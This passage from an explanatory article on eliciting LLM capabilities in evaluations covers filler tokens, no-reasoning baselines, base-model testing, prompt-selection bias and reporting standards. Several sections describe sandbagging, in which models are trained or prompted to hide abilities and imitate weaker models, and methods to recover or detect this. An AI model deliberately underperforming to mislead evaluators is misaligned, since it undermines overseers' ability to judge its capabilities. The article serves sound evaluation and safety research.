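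They also found a gain that parallel computation on the question can't explain. With no examples in the prompt, counting raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. The score was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so the model couldn't have been using those positions to work on the multiplication. The filler may have helped by moving the answer further from the question, or by changing how the answer position spread its attention. This is a small effect in one model, but it means that a gain from filler doesn't by itself show hidden reasoning. Brauer and colleagues have better evidence of hidden reasoning in DeepSeek V3, because they changed its answers by changing what was in the dots.

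### Filler in a base model

These recent results all come from models with instruction tuning or further training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, instead tested checkpoints of a base model, OLMo-2-13B, from throughout its pretraining. They used ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and inserted 64 line breaks before "Answer:" as filler.

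For most of pretraining, the filler lowered the score. From the middle of the second stage, which is the last 5% to 10% of training, the score with filler caught up with the score without it and then slightly exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version gained about one point from filler, on scores a little above 80%. Jang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, so formatting errors couldn't lower the score. The result covers one model on one test, but it gives no sign that filler elicits much from a base model.

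The smallest instruction-tuned model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, gained the most, up to 12.4 points. That figure is the best result over many kinds and amounts of filler, and the prompts had no solved examples, so it may not contradict Greenblatt's finding that weak models gain little. On multiple-choice questions, filler might also change which letter a weak model tends to output without improving its reasoning. Very long filler lowered scores for models of every size. With 8,192 spaces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 82.5% to 17.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing would score about 25%.

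### Why the results disagree

DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on equations but only 1.3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so the difference can't be due to the model alone. The equations need four operations in a row, while the arithmetic needs five to seven. If the longer chain doesn't fit in the network's layers, extra positions can't help. Opus 4.5 may gain on the same arithmetic because it can already fit more of those chains. GPT-5.5 scores 99.8% on similar problems without filler, so it has almost no room to improve. If this explanation is right, filler helps most with problems that a model can nearly do in one run. Varying the number of operations while keeping the rest of the prompt the same would be a good test of this conjecture.

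The effect also depends on the prompt. On the competition problems, Qwen3-235B gained 1.1 points from counting and 4.2 from repetition, so testing only counting would have shown almost no gain.

### What a no-reasoning score measures

Researchers often report a "no-CoT" score, which is a model's accuracy when it must answer without written steps. They use it as a baseline for measuring how much reasoning helps, or to estimate how much a model can work out without leaving reasoning that a human overseer could read. But this score also has an elicitation gap. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4 scored 44.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.2% with the plain prompt. With ten copies of each problem in the prompt, Opus 4 rose to 54.7% and Gemini overtook it with 60.3%.

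A no-CoT test also has to stop the model from reasoning in its response, which is difficult. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30.0 points on arithmetic from filler. But the model had written out its reasoning in about 90% of those responses, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had discarded them. The remaining 10% probably contained the easier problems. For Opus 4.5, the researchers could prevent this by supplying the word "Answer:" themselves, and its arithmetic score with filler fell from 67.4% to between 57% and 58%. A no-CoT score should therefore be reported with the share of responses discarded, the number of examples, and any filler or repetition.

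These corrections are small compared with the effect of written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason at length, 45.4 points more than with the plain no-CoT prompt. Counting to 300 recovered 5.8 of those points, or 13%. Most of the benefit on these problems evidently came from what the model wrote. A test of a base model could make the same comparison by replacing the model's written steps with an equal number of dots.

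## What the elicitation gap does to capability evaluations

If a model solves a problem that it can't have guessed or memorised, it is able to solve that problem. If it fails, it might still succeed when asked in a different way. A low score therefore sets a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit.

This asymmetry matters most when a developer treats a low score as a reason to omit safeguards. Suppose a rule required safeguards for any model that solves more than 60% of MATH500. Olmo-3-7B scores 42.2% with its default prompt and 77.9% with the "Okay" opening, so whether the rule applied would depend on the prompt. Developers make decisions of this form about weapons and hacking capabilities, though not about school mathematics.

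Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) uses OpenAI's o1-preview to show how a missed ability could affect a release decision. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its policy allowed the release of models rated medium or lower after safeguards. If the testers had missed an ability that would have raised the rating, OpenAI would have released a model that its own policy barred it from releasing.

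Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, uses the term "evals gap" for a broader problem, which is that safety policies require more good safety tests than exist. Poor elicitation is one part of this gap. Evaluators have no principled way to measure "how hard we tried", and no way to put an upper limit on a model's abilities. Apollo compares this to jailbreaking, where users typically get past a new model's restrictions within hours or days, even though its developer tried to get past them before release.

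A failed test is still some evidence that the ability is missing, and how much depends on the elicitation. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let d be the chance that the test would reveal it if so. If a model without the ability always fails, then

P(able | failed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50% and the model fails a weak test that would reveal the ability 30% of the time (d = 30%), the probability that the model has the ability falls only to 41%. If it fails a thorough test with d at 95%, the probability falls to about 5%. The reported score could be the same in both cases, so a reader needs some idea of d to interpret it.

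### The argument over testing base models

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated whether developers should run dangerous-capability tests on base models as well as on the versions they had trained further. The argument for testing base models was that training on human feedback can teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. For example, a chess program trained to give people a hard game but never win would have a low rating because it would always lose. But it would have to play very well to lose narrowly to a strong opponent, and a test of the original program would show that skill.

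The reply was that developers mostly train models in the opposite direction, to be good at programming and long tasks, which are also among the abilities that most worry safety testers. Concealment is a more serious concern for tasks such as making biological weapons, which developers train models to refuse. Even there, according to the reply, it is better to test a "helpful-only" model, trained to do its best on every request, because base models do poorly on long, open-ended tasks.

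The main evidence came from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, it published a comparison of several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server, fixing a faulty computer system and answering science questions with access to the web. Each version worked as an agent, repeatedly choosing a command to run and reading the result. The base model's prompt included a demonstration of how an agent behaves.

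| Version of GPT-4 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple agent | 5 ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, simple agent | 30 ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, METR's best agent | 38 ± 6 |

METR's best agent had more tools and a better prompt than the simple agent. It also generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. Even so, its gain over the simple agent was not statistically significant.

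The low base-model score supports the reply, but METR spent only a day or two on that agent and thought better results were likely. METR's choice of tasks may also have widened the differences, because it left out some groups of tasks on which an agent built on the newer GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded. A long agent task also gives a base model many chances to drift into some other kind of document, so the result is weaker evidence about short problems like those in MATH500.

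METR found that OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* overstates this work by citing it as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version. The two effects were comparable, and METR's own improvements had a smaller effect than either. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a common unit for such comparisons. Its "compute-equivalent gain" is the amount of extra training compute that would improve a model as much as a given prompt, tool or other enhancement.

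Later evidence mostly supports the reply for abilities that developers train on purpose. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* estimates that unelicited ability has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because RL now brings out much of what is easy to reach. It adds that messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may be an exception.

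Base models still have some value as a second test. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when given hundreds of attempts, so a base model may produce solutions that its trained version no longer does. A base model may also do better when a task appears as it would in the training data, such as a chess game in standard notation. But a low score from a base model is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, because it may not have attempted the task.

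### Tests with a known answer

To estimate how often elicitation works, researchers need models with known abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Other researchers can then try to bring out the ability without the password, and measure how much they recover of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password.

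Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model possesses any ability that it exhibits under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking the model to act as a professional translator would be reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt would not. By this standard, the worked examples that taught PaLM to join the last letters of words may not count as a reasonable prompt.

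Fine-tuning recovered much of the hidden ability with very little data. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model that was often wrong wrote them, the locked model did better than that weaker model but never matched the score it got when given the password.

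*The Elicitation Game* compared more methods on locked models. According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but adding a steering vector could not. Only fine-tuning worked on programming.

Le and colleagues think steering failed because the vector was added in the wrong way. In one locked model, the hidden state's position along the relevant direction was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the state about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Adding 30 would move the state only to +2 and appear to have no effect. They instead set the position directly to its value in the unlocked model. Across eleven locked models, this recovered between 94% and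 101% of the hidden ability on average, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning.

However, this method needs examples of the model working honestly, which Le and colleagues got by using the password. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples were enough, but someone testing an unfamiliar model might have none. When they built the reference without the password, they recovered only about 28% on questions about hazardous knowledge.

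Both methods also failed on a model with a stronger lock, which disrupts its hidden states whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, and steering made the score slightly worse. On a similar model released with *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% when Le and colleagues measured only the probability of each answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they estimated the real recovery at 35%.

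No method worked best on every model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used prompts to make four models underperform on MMLU, then tried to undo the effect. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Underperforming | Opening words supplied | Five solved examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
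| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, worked best on three models. Solved examples worked best on Qwen3 but made Mistral do worse. Llama scored slightly higher after fine-tuning than Qwen3 did under any of these methods, but a tester who used only solved examples would have concluded that Qwen3 was far more capable.

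Niyigaba and colleagues found that prompting password-locked versions of a smaller Mistral model with five solved examples beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, with scores of 57.8% and 39.2% for the base version. This seems to conflict with Le and colleagues' success with fine-tuning, but Niyigaba and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned on only a few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

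In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team hid abilities in some models and another team tried to identify those models. Prompting was unreliable, partly because the models with hidden abilities had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from a test on which the model was underperforming restored full performance in every such model. Demonstrations from other tests didn't help, perhaps because they gave the model nothing to correct.

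Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that had no lock. This made it harder for the team to identify locked models, but it didn't interfere with measuring ability, since those models had been under-elicited too. So a rise after fine-tuning isn't evidence that a model's ability was deliberately hidden.

These experiments give only rough guidance on the value of d for an ordinary base model. A base model hasn't been trained to hide its mathematical ability, so its abilities may be easier to elicit than those of a password-locked model. But it has no password that would show the researcher its maximum score. If fine-tuning raises its score, some of the gain may be new learning.

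### Twenty-nine examples and model size

Fine-tuning on very little data is one way to limit new learning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Training a tiny add-on, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, also produced large gains. Because 29 solutions can't cover much mathematics, the model must already have had most of what it needed. It was already instruction-tuned, however, so the result doesn't show that a pure base model would respond the same way.

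The same training gave the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions small gains or made them worse, even though it made them better at predicting unseen traces. These models may have lacked the underlying ability, but the result again shows only that one method failed. Other methods, such as the "Okay" opening and RL that rewarded only a readable answer, have produced large gains in other small models.

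Using one elicitation method for models of every size can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a method brings out 90% of what a large model can do but only 30% of what a small one can, true abilities of 80% and 40% would produce scores of 72% and 12%. The large model would look six times as capable as the small one when it was only twice as capable.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

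Trying harder also creates the opposite error. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 20% on a contest with 30 questions, whichever of 20 prompts the tester uses. The standard error of each prompt's score is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 percentage points. Among 20 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 20 prompts would therefore score about 14 points too high, or 34% instead of 20%, although no prompt is better than any other. On a contest this small, that is only four extra correct answers.

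The 14-point figure is for independent errors. In practice, prompts tested on the same questions tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the expected excess. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 10 points. A larger test reduces it more, to 3.3 points with 500 questions, even if the errors are independent.

Because of this bias, a score may not be a lower limit on a model's capability. The model in the example scored 34% with its best prompt, but its true accuracy was 20% with every prompt. Researchers can inflate scores in the same way when they choose the steering strength, sampling temperature or amount of filler that does best on the test questions.

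The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, as Wang and colleagues did with their "Okay" opening. In the example, the winning prompt's expected score on 30 new questions would be 20%. The standard error would still be 7 points, but luck would be as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

In its example guidelines for testers, METR (2024) recommends the same split between a development set for improving the agent and a test set for the final score. If the agent scores much higher on the development set, the tester may have fitted the method to those particular tasks. METR then suggests also testing a less heavily tuned agent, since the tuning may have lowered performance on new tasks.

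The guidelines also sort failures by cause into spurious and real. Spurious failures, such as when a program cuts off the instructions or the model ignores a formatting rule, have a simple, general fix. Testers may fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. They should try to prevent real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, while working on the development set, but must not fix any that occur in the final test. Most of the failures of attempting and grading described earlier for Qwen2.5-Math would count as spurious, while wrong solutions would usually count as real.

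Finally, METR recommends a safety margin for improvements that someone might make after the test. Its GPT-4 results show how much the right margin depends on the starting point. METR's best agent scored 8 points higher than the June 2023 release and 33 points higher than the base model. METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

### Requirements and reporting

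Since 2025, rules for developers have begun to mention elicitation explicitly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" in their model evaluations. The methods must minimise under-elicitation and match both how the model is expected to be used and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and more computation per answer.

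Tests that match what likely misusers can do should differ between models. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so a prompt-only test would be too weak. For a model that people can reach only through a company's website, prompting may be closer to what an attacker could do, unless someone steals the weights.

The Code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission planned to enforce from August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A safety framework that METR (2025) annotated against the Code and the law also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, along with safety margins. Neither requirement removes Apollo's difficulty, because a company can use the best known methods and still not know how much capability they miss.

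Government evaluators are writing more practical guidance. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, includes elicitation experiments as a step in running an automated test. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

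Academic papers often leave out the information that readers would need to judge the elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They could extract the full text of about a quarter of them. These are the shares of full texts that stated each setting, among papers where it applied:

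| Setting | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2 |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2 |

Only 2.2% of abstracts stated the reasoning mode, so someone who reads just the abstract will rarely know whether a low score came from a model that was allowed to reason. The last row of the table is a strict standard, since a paper fails it by leaving out a single setting. A paper may also have used a suitable setting without reporting it. Gringras and Salahshoor audited what papers disclose and didn't rerun any tests to see whether better elicitation would change the results.

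Small losses from several settings can add up, though. In their illustration, nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance leave 63% of it, and nine that each preserve 90% leave 39%. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice one setting can make up for another.

Reporting has improved slowly. The share of papers that stated every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the part of 2026 that the audit covered. Over the whole period, the share was highest in programming, at 2.4%, and none of the 705 education papers stated every applicable setting.
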